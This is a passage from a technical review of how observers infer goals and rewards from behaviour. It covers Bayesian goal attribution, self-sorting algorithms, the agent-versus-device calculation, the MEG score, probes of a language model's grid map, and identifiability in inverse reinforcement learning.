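But switching would help only if success had already happened, and then a further success would be worth nothing. The agent should therefore plan as if it has not succeeded yet, since its actions matter only in that case. Always outputting 0 then succeeds with probability 1, and always outputting 1 with probability 3/4. In what McGregor and colleagues call value-laden filtering, the attributed beliefs update on what the system sensed and did, and also on success not having happened, even though it may have. They prove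 that an attribution updated this way always remains allowed if the system is optimal among all possible systems. This can fail for systems with limited memory, such as the driver.

An observer can instead interpret the program as using ordinary Bayesian updating by imagining a different environment, in which no success can follow the first. After one step, the chance that nothing more can be gained is then 3/4. Always outputting 0 has a 4/16 chance of a further success and always outputting 1 has a 3/16 chance, so the program is again doing the right thing. Behaviour therefore does not determine what a system believes, what it wants or how it updates its beliefs.

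### Weighing goals by their probability

If many goals are allowed, *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a formula for how probable each one is. Preference utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Applying it to a physical world requires knowing which things in that world have preferences and what those preferences are.

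Oesterheld's worlds are cellular automata. Such a world consists of cells, each in one of a finite number of states, and a fixed rule that updates them all at every step. An observer can see everything in it, but nothing in it is marked as an agent. Oesterheld calls any pattern of states on a finite set of cells a structure. A utility function u gives a number to each complete history of the world. The probability that u is the goal of a structure str that exists at time i is

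P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i).

The first term on the right, the likelihood, is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put that structure there at that time. Alexander distinguished the robot's goal from the goal of whoever had it built. Oesterheld treats the structure's goal as that of an imagined builder, because nothing in the physical world is the structure's "true intention".

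The likelihood is higher for structures that serve u well, but low if many other structures would serve u equally well, because the chooser might have picked any of them. This is why we don't say that an organism wants to increase entropy, even though entropy increases around it, since entropy would increase with almost anything else in its place.

The prior, P(u), is how plausible the goal is before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests a formal version of Occam's razor that makes a utility function less probable the more symbols it takes to write down. Without such a prior, the most probable goal would often be that this exact structure should exist, since a chooser with that goal would certainly pick it. This resembles the belief that the blue-minimizing robot must follow its own program or lose all hope.

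An invented example shows how much depends on the prior. Suppose that a hundred different programs would get rid of blue equally well. A builder who wanted less blue would choose the robot's actual program with probability 0.01, while a builder who wanted exactly that program would choose it with probability 1. Suppose also that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its prior. If wanting the exact program takes ten more bits to describe than wanting less blue, its prior is 1,024 times smaller, and wanting less blue is about ten times as probable. If it takes only five more bits, its prior is 32 times smaller, and wanting the exact program is about three times as probable. The number of bits depends on the programming language used to describe the goals, and Oesterheld accepts that the priors are ultimately subjective. This difficulty remains even under the simplifying assumption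 that the chooser is roughly rational, so that only the goal has to be inferred and not the planner as well.

Oesterheld does not need to single out one goal. The welfare of a structure in a history h is an average over all goals, weighted by their probabilities:

U = Σ P(u | str@i) · u(h), summed over every utility function u.

Total welfare adds this up over every structure that ever exists. A meaningless structure should mostly get constant utility functions, which give every history the same score and so don't affect any choice. Averaging is a sensible way to act when several goals fit, but the result depends on the scale of each utility function. Doubling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it makes them count twice as much in the sum. Oesterheld sets this problem aside.

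The formula also cannot be computed, even for a very simple automaton, and specifying the likelihood seems to require an agreed theory of rational choice. Oesterheld notes that trivial structures with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this is hard to check.

### Sorting algorithms as goal seekers

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) experimented on short programs whose code is completely known. They used the sorting of numbers as a simple model of how cells arrange themselves into a body. Their term "goal" means an end state that a system can still reach, at least to some extent, despite obstacles.

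Normally one central program sorts the whole list. Zhang and colleagues compared this with versions in which each number, which they call a cell, follows its own rule:

- A bubble cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
- An insertion cell swaps only to the left, and only once the cells to its left are in order.
- A selection cell aims for a particular position, at first the leftmost. It takes that position if the cell there is larger, and otherwise aims one place further right.

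They sorted lists of 100 numbers and repeated each experiment 100 times. In some runs they froze one, two or three cells. Some frozen cells could not start a swap but could be moved by others, and some could not move at all. With either kind of frozen cell, the lists that sorted themselves had fewer errors than the centrally sorted ones. With three immovable cells, the bubble version left an average of 5.37 cells out of order and the selection version 2.91.

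The claim about goals rests on detours. Zhang and colleagues define sortedness as the percentage of cells that are larger than the cell to their left, with the first cell always counted as correct. Sortedness sometimes fell during a run and then rose again. They call this delayed gratification, and measure it by comparing each rise with the fall before it. The average scores for the self-sorting versions were:

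| Frozen cells | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Insertion | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.19 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret this using an example from William James, in which magnets separated by a piece of wood press against it and never go around. On this view, a system has a basic form of intelligence if it can temporarily move away from its goal to get past an obstacle. They recognise that something wandering at random would also sometimes move backwards. They therefore emphasise that the scores rise with the number of frozen cells, even though the cells have no rule for responding to a frozen neighbour or checking whether their last move worked.

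The evidence for this interpretation is weak. Most of the detouring happens with no obstacle present, and three frozen cells raise the insertion score by only about 8%. The selection version shows no clear trend. More importantly, whether there is a detour at all depends on how one measures progress. Zhang and colleagues use sortedness, which is 75% for the list 2, 4, 1, 3 because only the 1 is smaller than the number to its left. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3 and lowers sortedness to 50%. By their measure, this is a step backwards, even though two more swaps then put the whole list in order.

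Another measure counts the pairs of numbers that are in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The original list has three: 2 and 1, 4 and 1, and 4 and 3. After the first swap it has two, and after the next two swaps it has none. With or without frozen cells, the bubble and insertion rules only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each swap removes exactly one wrongly ordered pair. By this measure, these lists never move away from their goal, and in that respect they are like James's magnets. The two measures have the same sorted list as the goal and differ only in how far from it they place an unsorted list. Frozen cells change the route, but the scores do not show that the list gives up progress to get around them.

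Zhang and colleagues also found a behaviour unrelated to sorting. They gave the cells in one list different rules at random and measured the proportion of neighbouring cells that followed the same rule. The proportion began at 0.5 and rose during sorting, to a peak of 0.72 for bubble and selection cells, 0.69 for selection and insertion, and 0.65 for bubble and insertion. In control runs, where the cells had different labels but identical rules, the peaks were 0.65, 0.57 and 0.61, so the extra clustering was between 0.04 and 0.12. Zhang and colleagues write that the cells act as though they had a strong affinity for their own kind, although no rule refers to a cell's type.

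An anonymous forum post by vladiim, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, objects that giving each number its own rule changes what is being studied. The result is a collection of simple agents rather than a classical sorting algorithm, and researchers have known for decades that such collections produce unexpected patterns. This is a reasonable objection to calling the clustering a hidden ability of familiar algorithms. However, it does not apply to the detours, which the centrally run versions also showed, and it does not explain why these particular cells cluster.

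Differences in speed might explain the clustering. A list of selection cells needs about 1,100 swaps to sort itself, while bubble and insertion lists each need about 2,450 to 2,500. Faster cells could reach their places early and sit together until slower ones arrive and separate them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used lists with repeated values, where cells of equal value can stay next to each other even after sorting. Clustering lasted to the end when selection cells were mixed with slower ones. In the mix of bubble and insertion cells, which are about equally fast, it peaked 13% of the way through the sort. Zhang and colleagues accept that speed can explain the clustering.

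They also write that "there is no magic here", since everything follows from the rules, but they argue that talk of goals and preferences can help predict systems like this. In this study, such talk did not predict the clustering, which they found by running the code and described as an affinity afterwards. Their own definition of a goal suggests a better test, which is to break up the clusters and see whether they form again. For bubble and insertion cells, the result can be worked out from the code. If someone takes a sorted list with repeated values and swaps cells of equal value until the two types are thoroughly mixed, the values are still in order, so no cell moves and the clusters do not come back.

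## Telling agents from devices in a grid world

For every deterministic program, there is a goal that explains it perfectly, so finding a goal that fits proves little. A stricter test is to list the candidate goals in advance and check whether any of them predicts behaviour better than a mechanical rule. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this test into a calculation. They call a system a device if an observer describes it by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by what it optimises.

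In this usage, a system that merely reacts can still be an agent. One part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, picks a move from the current position without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. A falling stone is better described mechanically, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. Orseau and his co-authors place the thermostat on the border between agent and device because its mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple.

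### Two sets of explanations

The test world is a small grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right, one cell at a time. The observer calculates how probable the triangle's moves would be if it were a device and if it were an agent.

A device's move depends on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or a balloon of any of the four colours. That makes 24 possible situations with four moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. The observer doesn't know the rule at first and learns it from the triangle's moves. In a new situation, the observer gives each move a probability of 1/4. After the triangle has gone left once in that situation, the observer gives left a probability of 2/5, and after nine left moves out of nine, the probability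 is 10/13.

An agent heads for one balloon by the shortest route, with occasional slips. The observer starts with equal probabilities for the four balloons and learns how often the agent slips. If only one move is best at each step, that move has probability 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one correct move and 3/4 after two. A route of T steps to a given balloon without slips therefore has probability 1/(T + 1). If two moves are equally good, they share the probability.

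The likelihood of a path is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of this likelihood, so each decrease of one means the path is about 2.7 times as probable.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
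| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changing balloons midway | 64.49 | 30.30 (92.14 if agents cannot change goals) |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Bayes' rule turns each row into a probability. If the observer thinks beforehand that an agent and a device are equally likely, then after the straight walk to the magenta balloon

P(agent) = e^(−11.31) / (e^(−11.31) + e^(−18.16)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−6.85)) ≈ 0.999.

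The odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. For circling and following walls, the odds favour a device just as clearly.

### What the verdicts depend on

The odds measure how confident the observer should be that the system is an agent, not how agent-like it is. The wasteful route to the blue balloon gives odds of about 98,000 to 1 for an agent, far higher than the direct walk, because the long path gives the observer many moves to learn from.

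The odds also compare only two sets of explanations, and both may be poor. For the random path, they favour a device by about 12 to 1. But guessing each of the 100 moves with probability 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either set. If "moves at random" had been included as a third explanation, it would have been about 20 times as probable as the device.

For the path that switches balloons, the odds are about a trillion to one in favor of a device if an agent must keep one goal throughout. When Orseau and colleagues also included agents that may change goals, with a probability that shrinks as the path gets longer, the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favor of an agent. This addition is reasonable because people do change their minds, but the devices had no similar way to change rules midway.

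The list of goals matters even more. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that this description loses its appeal once one sees the simple rule behind the path. Their calculation did not test this description, because the only goals on the list were the four balloons. Adding a goal of not bumping into walls might not have changed the verdict. Every move in open space satisfies that goal equally well, so it predicts almost nothing.

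Adding a more specific goal can reverse a verdict. Suppose someone adds a fifth goal, to keep going clockwise around one particular loop, which is exactly what the circling triangle does. The 25 moves then have a probability of 1/5 × 1/26, or 1/130, which gives a score of 4.87, compared with 18.01 for the device. The odds that the triangle is an agent are then about 500,000 to 1. To keep the original verdict, the observer would have to give the loop goal a prior probability below about one in 2.5 million.

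The general version of the theory does allow for such a prior because, like Oesterheld's formula, it favours goals and rules with short descriptions. But if only description length counts, the list of devices includes a general planner that can imitate any agent, so describing something as an agent can never shorten the description by more than the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for slow computation. If agents' planning is not penalised too, everything may look like an agent, so they propose compensating, for example by counting the length of a goal twice. The boundary between agents and devices therefore depends partly on how the observer penalises computation. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this approach can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

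The experiments also did not test whether the goals would still hold if the environment changed. The balloons stayed in place, and the experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves. If a program had been steering the triangle, they could have moved the magenta balloon and checked whether the triangle followed it.

### Scoring a mouse by its predictability

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. The score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares. The cheese is equally likely to be in the left or the right square, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time.

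The observer first gives the goal a utility, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, the observer then finds the most random policy that achieves it. Choosing the most random one avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. In this example, these policies go towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).

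The number β expresses how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At zero the mouse tosses a coin, and as β grows it almost never misses. The best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which gives exactly 0.8. The score is the average log probability of the mouse's moves under this policy, minus the same average for a coin toss:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, the highest possible score for one choice between two moves. A mouse that always turns left is just as predictable, but it scores zero for that goal because it finds the cheese only half the time. It would score 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the cheese goal, because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues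 note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

Doubling the utility doesn't change the MEG score, because halving β then gives the same policy. MEG therefore avoids the problem of scale that Oesterheld had to set aside. Path length is still a problem, because the maximum score rises with the number of decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent must reach a goal in the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blows the agent one square closer to the cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero, as it should.

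A second test looked at optimal agents as the goal was enlarged from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward fell, because a larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that anything is aiming for it. When a neural network searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed high, because the network could find a narrower goal consisting of only the nearest squares, which is where the agent went. This is a warning for value learning, because a helper that relied on the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour would see no value in the other squares, even though the agent was indifferent between all of them.

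Under this measure, a thermostat also never scores higher for a goal about its sensor reading than for one about the room's temperature. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome. An agent that is goal-directed towards next week must therefore also appear goal-directed towards tomorrow. The result applies to any thermostat, because heating affects the sensor reading only by changing the room's temperature. The two scores are equal if the sensor is exact, or if a bag of ice lowers every reading by eight degrees.

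### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its objections use modified versions of the mouse example.

If the grid contains no cheese, no route is better than any other, and a mouse searching for cheese behaves like one wandering at random. Rajcic and Søgaard object that every agent would count as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that the score in such cases is zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it is a weak objection if the score is read as evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend. A grid without cheese gives no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, so testing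 for that goal requires a grid that contains some.

A stone in the mouse's place cannot move, so its best behaviour and its random behaviour are the same, and it scores zero for every goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proof may already cover this case.

They think a black hole is a harder case. The mouse ends up inside whichever way it goes, and they say the verdict depends on how one formalises "affecting" the outcome. But as they describe the case, the mouse scores zero by definition, because all moves lead to the same utility and the most random policy that achieves it is a coin toss. They are right that another choice of variables could change this. If the observer records which side the mouse enters from, a mouse that always enters from the left scores 0.69 for doing so.

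Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat it now or just to have it. If the grid only contains cheddar, the goals "cheese" and "cheddar" get the same score. An experimenter can separate them by putting cheddar on one side and brie on the other. A mouse that always chooses the cheddar then scores 0.69 for cheddar and zero for cheese in general. This works for any two goals someone thinks to compare, as long as they lead to different choices, but a goal can always be specified in more detail.

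The measure does not help to decide when to stop adding details to the utility. Letting the utility depend on more details never lowers the best score, and if it may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the observer choose which variables the utility may depend on, and they mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative. Without either restriction, the measure allows the trivial goals described in the previous section.

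Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If both mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that turns away may be bluffing or just have a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the calculations grow very quickly. This limits the measure's practical use, including for people, who constantly respond to one another.

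They suggest that a measure which allows for ability might deal with the stone and the black hole. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result within the system's abilities − random result).

A weak system that does its best scores 1. For the stone, however, all three results are the same, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. The measure is more useful for systems that can do something but don't. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues asked eight language models to build the tallest tower they could from two blocks, using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. They estimated each model's ability from separate tests of the same skills. Most models did worse than those tests implied, often because they took too few measurements.

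### Four choices behind any verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take the observer's choices as their subject. They argue that one can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, which consists of four commitments:

1. A boundary between the system and its surroundings. A stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the environment.
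2. A set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not, while a bird flapping its wings is.
3. A principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. One can say that a rock wants to roll downhill, or that a broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees wants to set the room to 20.
4. A standard for which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A fixed rule responds to its inputs, but it always responds to the same input in the same way.

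*Agents and Devices* makes all four commitments. It draws the boundary around the triangle and treats the triangle as the source of its moves, although the experimenters chose them. Only reaching a balloon counts as a goal, and the triangle counts as adapting if its moves suit its position on the map. The loop example shows how much can depend on the third commitment alone, which is the choice of what counts as a goal.

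Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. They show that verdicts about agency need these commitments, but calling the choice of frame arbitrary goes further than the argument requires. They suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict, and Dennett would add that this is an objective matter. But good prediction doesn't settle whether an AI should help with a goal. The loop goal predicts the circling triangle perfectly, yet few people would want an AI to help the triangle go round.

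### Looking inside a language model

One response to these problems is to look for goals inside the system. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests that intervene on a system to check whether it stores information about a goal or only appears to have one. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) fine-tuned a language model in two ways, grading either every word fragment of an answer or only a few. They regard the sparser grading as closer to pursuing a distant goal. A classifier given the models' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds of training, even on a second set of mathematics problems.

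Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems can have the same goal and implement it quite differently. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier given the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used activity instead of weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of classifier they used may explain the failure. Their better argument is the example of a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow. The mouse is searching for cheese, but nothing inside it represents cheese as such.

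Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from fully open to mazes. Every move was optimal in open grids, but only about two thirds were in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a particular layout.

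When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who considered only the goal in the prompt would have treated these detours as random mistakes.

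The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. It blurred the walls, but on average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. This let the researchers ask whether a bad move on the real map was a good one on the map inside the model:

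| Obstacle density (0 = fully open grid) | Moves optimal on the real map | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Bad moves that the decoded map makes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over all conditions, 58% of the bad moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. An observer could also explain the behaviour of the thermostat under its bag of ice by attributing a false belief to it, but had to choose that belief to fit the behaviour. The researchers trained the probe on real maps rather than on the model's moves, so the belief they attribute to the model has some support independent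 of its behaviour.

That support is limited. In most conditions the real map predicted the model's moves better than the decoded one, so the model must have used information the probe missed. On the smallest grids, 87% of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right on the real one. The researchers also don't report how often a bad move would look optimal on a blurred map by chance. This could be common in open grids, where two of the four moves are often equally good.

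Arghal and colleagues used another probe to look for plans in the model's activity. The probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning improved predictions of up to four moves but made longer ones worse. The map also became harder to decode after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activity represents from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

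To test whether this activity guides the model, they copied parts of it from a run in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the places where the probes had decoded the map, but copying all the layers at once did. What the probe decodes from one layer may therefore be only a trace of the information the model acts on.

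## Artificial agents whose reward is known

A simulated agent can have a goal in a stricter sense than a language model following a prompt, because its program contains a reward for every move and a procedure that maximises the total. Most of the work described here dates from 1999 to 2021 and belongs to the same line of research as Kalman's question about which cost function a controller minimises.

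### A corridor with three cells

In an invented example, an agent moves along a corridor of three cells. It can press left or right, and pressing left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. It earns a reward of 1 for entering cell 3, which is absorbing, meaning that the agent stays there whatever it presses. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The best policy is always to press right, which is worth 0.9 from cell 1 and 1 from cell 2. Pressing left first would reduce the total to 0.81 from either cell.

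Suppose an observer knows how the corridor works and sees the agent press right everywhere. The true reward explains this behavior, but so do at least three other rewards.

**Zero for everything.** As before, this fits any policy.

The reward is 1 for each press of "right", which must include presses in cell 3, where the button no longer moves the agent. If those presses earned nothing, the agent would earn more by moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever.

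**A shaped reward.** The observer gives every cell a number called a potential, here 5 for cell 2 and 0 for the others. Each move then earns its true reward, plus 0.9 times the potential of the cell entered, minus the potential of the cell left:

- from cell 1 to cell 2: 0.9 × 5 = +4.5
- from cell 2 to cell 3: 1 − 5 = −4
- from cell 2 back to cell 1: −5

Walking from cell 1 to cell 3 now earns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, the same as before. In cell 2, pressing right earns −4, while going back to cell 1 first earns −5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −4.19, so right is still better. The rewards make the agent appear to like the middle cell and dislike its destination, but its behavior hasn't changed.

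Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind never changes the best policy. Along any path, all the potentials cancel except the one at the start, so every plan that begins in a given cell gains or loses the same amount. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this result holds in every environment, but that shaping doesn't account for all the rewards that fit a policy in one particular environment. The reward for pressing right is one that shaping doesn't account for.

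In a variant of this setup, the goal moves to cell 1 and the agent starts in the middle. The walk now ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, so presses there no longer earn reward. Cell 3 becomes an ordinary cell at the right-hand end, where pressing right leaves the agent in place.

| Reward | First move from cell 2, goal on the right | First move from cell 2, goal on the left |
|---|---|---|
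| 1 for entering the goal (true) | right | left |
| Zero | either | either |
| 1 for pressing right | right | right |
| Shaped, recorded by move | right | left |
| Shaped, recorded by cell and button | right | right |

In the fourth row, the observer applies the shaping rule to the new corridor. Entering the goal from the middle still earns −4 and stepping away from it −5, so the prediction is correct. In the last row, the observer has instead recorded −4 for pressing right in cell 2 and −5 for pressing left there. Under these records, pressing left in the new corridor earns −5 and ends the walk. Pressing right earns −4, and the agent can then stay at the right-hand end with no further penalty, because the observer recorded zero for presses in cell 3.

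The true reward also fails if the observer records it by cell and button. It then becomes 1 for pressing right in cell 2, and the agent would shuttle between cells 2 and 3 to collect it repeatedly. The two records fitted the old corridor equally well but lead to different predictions in the new one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show more generally that a shaped reward that depends only on the state and the action has the old environment's transition probabilities built into it, so it need not produce the same behaviour once they change.

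Even a reward that predicts every move can mislead a helper. Suppose the helper can lift the agent out of cell 2 and end the walk there. Under the true reward, this lowers the agent's total reward by 1. An observer who uses the shaped reward and counts the exit as zero would conclude that it raises the total by 4. The observer can avoid the mistake by subtracting 5 for leaving cell 2 by any route, but the agent's past behaviour gives no reason to do so.

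### What further observation can settle

In 2000 Ng and Russell described exactly which rewards fit an optimal policy. In every state, following the policy must earn at least as much as trying another action once and then returning to the policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

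R lists the reward of each state. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The inverse adds up discounted future rewards.

In the corridor, let the reward depend only on the cell where the agent finds itself after each step, including every further step in cell 3. If the three cells are worth r₁, r₂ and r₃, always pressing right is optimal when

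1.9r₃ ≥ r₁ + 0.9r₂ and 0.9r₃ + 0.1r₂ ≥ r₁.

The values 0, 0 and 1 satisfy both conditions, and so do three zeros. The values 0, 2 and 1 also fit, although they make the middle cell twice as good as the last. The agent still moves on because it can't stay in the middle, and going back to re-enter it wastes a step. Ng and Russell chose, from the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the widest margin. This choice is a convention, and the agent's behaviour provides no evidence for it.

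Amin and Singh let the observer experiment instead. If someone adds a "stay" button to the corridor, an agent with values 0, 2 and 1 will stop in the middle, where it can earn a total of 20 rather than the 10 it would earn by moving on, while an agent with values 0, 0 and 1 will keep going. They proved that an observer who can set up any transitions between the states can learn as much about the reward as is possible in a small, logarithmic number of experiments. If the observer has to choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

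No experiment can remove all ambiguity about the reward. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units and the starting point differ. Amin and Singh consider this harmless. The observer also can't rule out a reward of zero in every state, since an agent that doesn't care about anything might happen to do whatever the observer saw. They therefore require a method to be right only about agents that do care about something.

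This is consistent with the 1999 result that shaped rewards predict the same behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh assume that the reward depends only on the state reached, which excludes shaped rewards before the first experiment. The shaped reward for the corridor violates this assumption, because the agent receives a penalty of 5 for entering cell 1 from cell 2 but none for staying there.

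Cao and colleagues study an agent that also earns a bonus for acting randomly, equal to λ times the entropy of its choices. Such an agent takes every action with some probability, so its behaviour shows how much better one action is than another as well as which is best. Even so, an observer who knows λ and the whole policy π can choose any value v(s) for each state and find a reward that fits:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states).

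With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one value of v for each state. The simplest choice is to set v to zero everywhere. If the agent presses right 90% of the time and λ is 1, pressing right then earns ln 0.9, or about −0.11, and pressing left earns ln 0.1, or about −2.30. This is again the reward for pressing right, in a form suited to a noisy agent. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator, because it fits any such policy perfectly.

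Cao and colleagues proved that observing an agent act on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines that reward up to a constant. The corridor illustrates the discounting result. The observer chose the shaped numbers to fit a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent now discounts by 0.5, it still goes to the goal under the true reward. Under the shaped numbers, entering the goal from cell 2 still carries a penalty of 4, but shuttling between cells 2 and 1 for ever carries a total penalty of only 3.67, so the agent would never enter the goal. A programmer can change a simulated agent's discount factor by editing one number, but nobody can do this to a bacterium or a person.

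| What the observer sees | Assumptions about the agent | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | Optimal | Every reward that satisfies the inequalities, including zero |
| Environments of the observer's choice | Optimal, with a reward that depends only on the state (Amin and Singh) | Units, a constant, and whether the reward is zero |
| One environment | Noisy, with a known λ (Cao and colleagues) | One free number for each state |
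| Two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments | Noisy, with a known λ (Cao and colleagues) | A constant |

Rawat and Rust's August 2026 review compares this research with a branch of econometrics that has faced the same problem since the 1980s. Economists often add an anchor, an action whose reward they assume they know in every state. In the corridor, an observer might assume that pressing left always earns zero. For a noisy agent, this assumption determines all the other rewards and rules out the shaped reward. But if the agent dislikes going back, the inferred reward will be wrong even though it fits the agent's behavior perfectly. A recent study of people who read serial fiction used a more plausible anchor, assuming that giving up the story earns nothing further.

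Rawat and Rust conclude that inferring a unique reward still requires strong assumptions that are hard to check. They add that some predictions about new situations hold even when several rewards remain possible. Many applications don't need a unique reward. The largest application they know of, which Google Maps built from 110 million trips, improved route quality by 16% to 24%. It had to recommend good routes on real roads, and different rewards might do that equally well.

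### Splitting a policy into planner and reward

All of these results assume that the observer has a correct model of how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Arghal and colleagues cite work by Skalse and Abate (2023) on how inverse reinforcement learning performs worse when that model is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who has no such model.

They assume that the observer already knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, so further observation would reveal nothing new. The remaining task is to split the policy into a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) is the policy. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy anyway. So every reward is compatible with every policy. These pairs all fit the agent in the corridor:

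| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans ahead and maximises the total | 1 for entering the goal |
| Plans ahead and minimises the total | −1 for entering the goal |
| Always presses right, whatever the reward | Zero |
| Maximises the next reward only | 1 for pressing right |
| Minimises the next reward only | −1 for pressing right |

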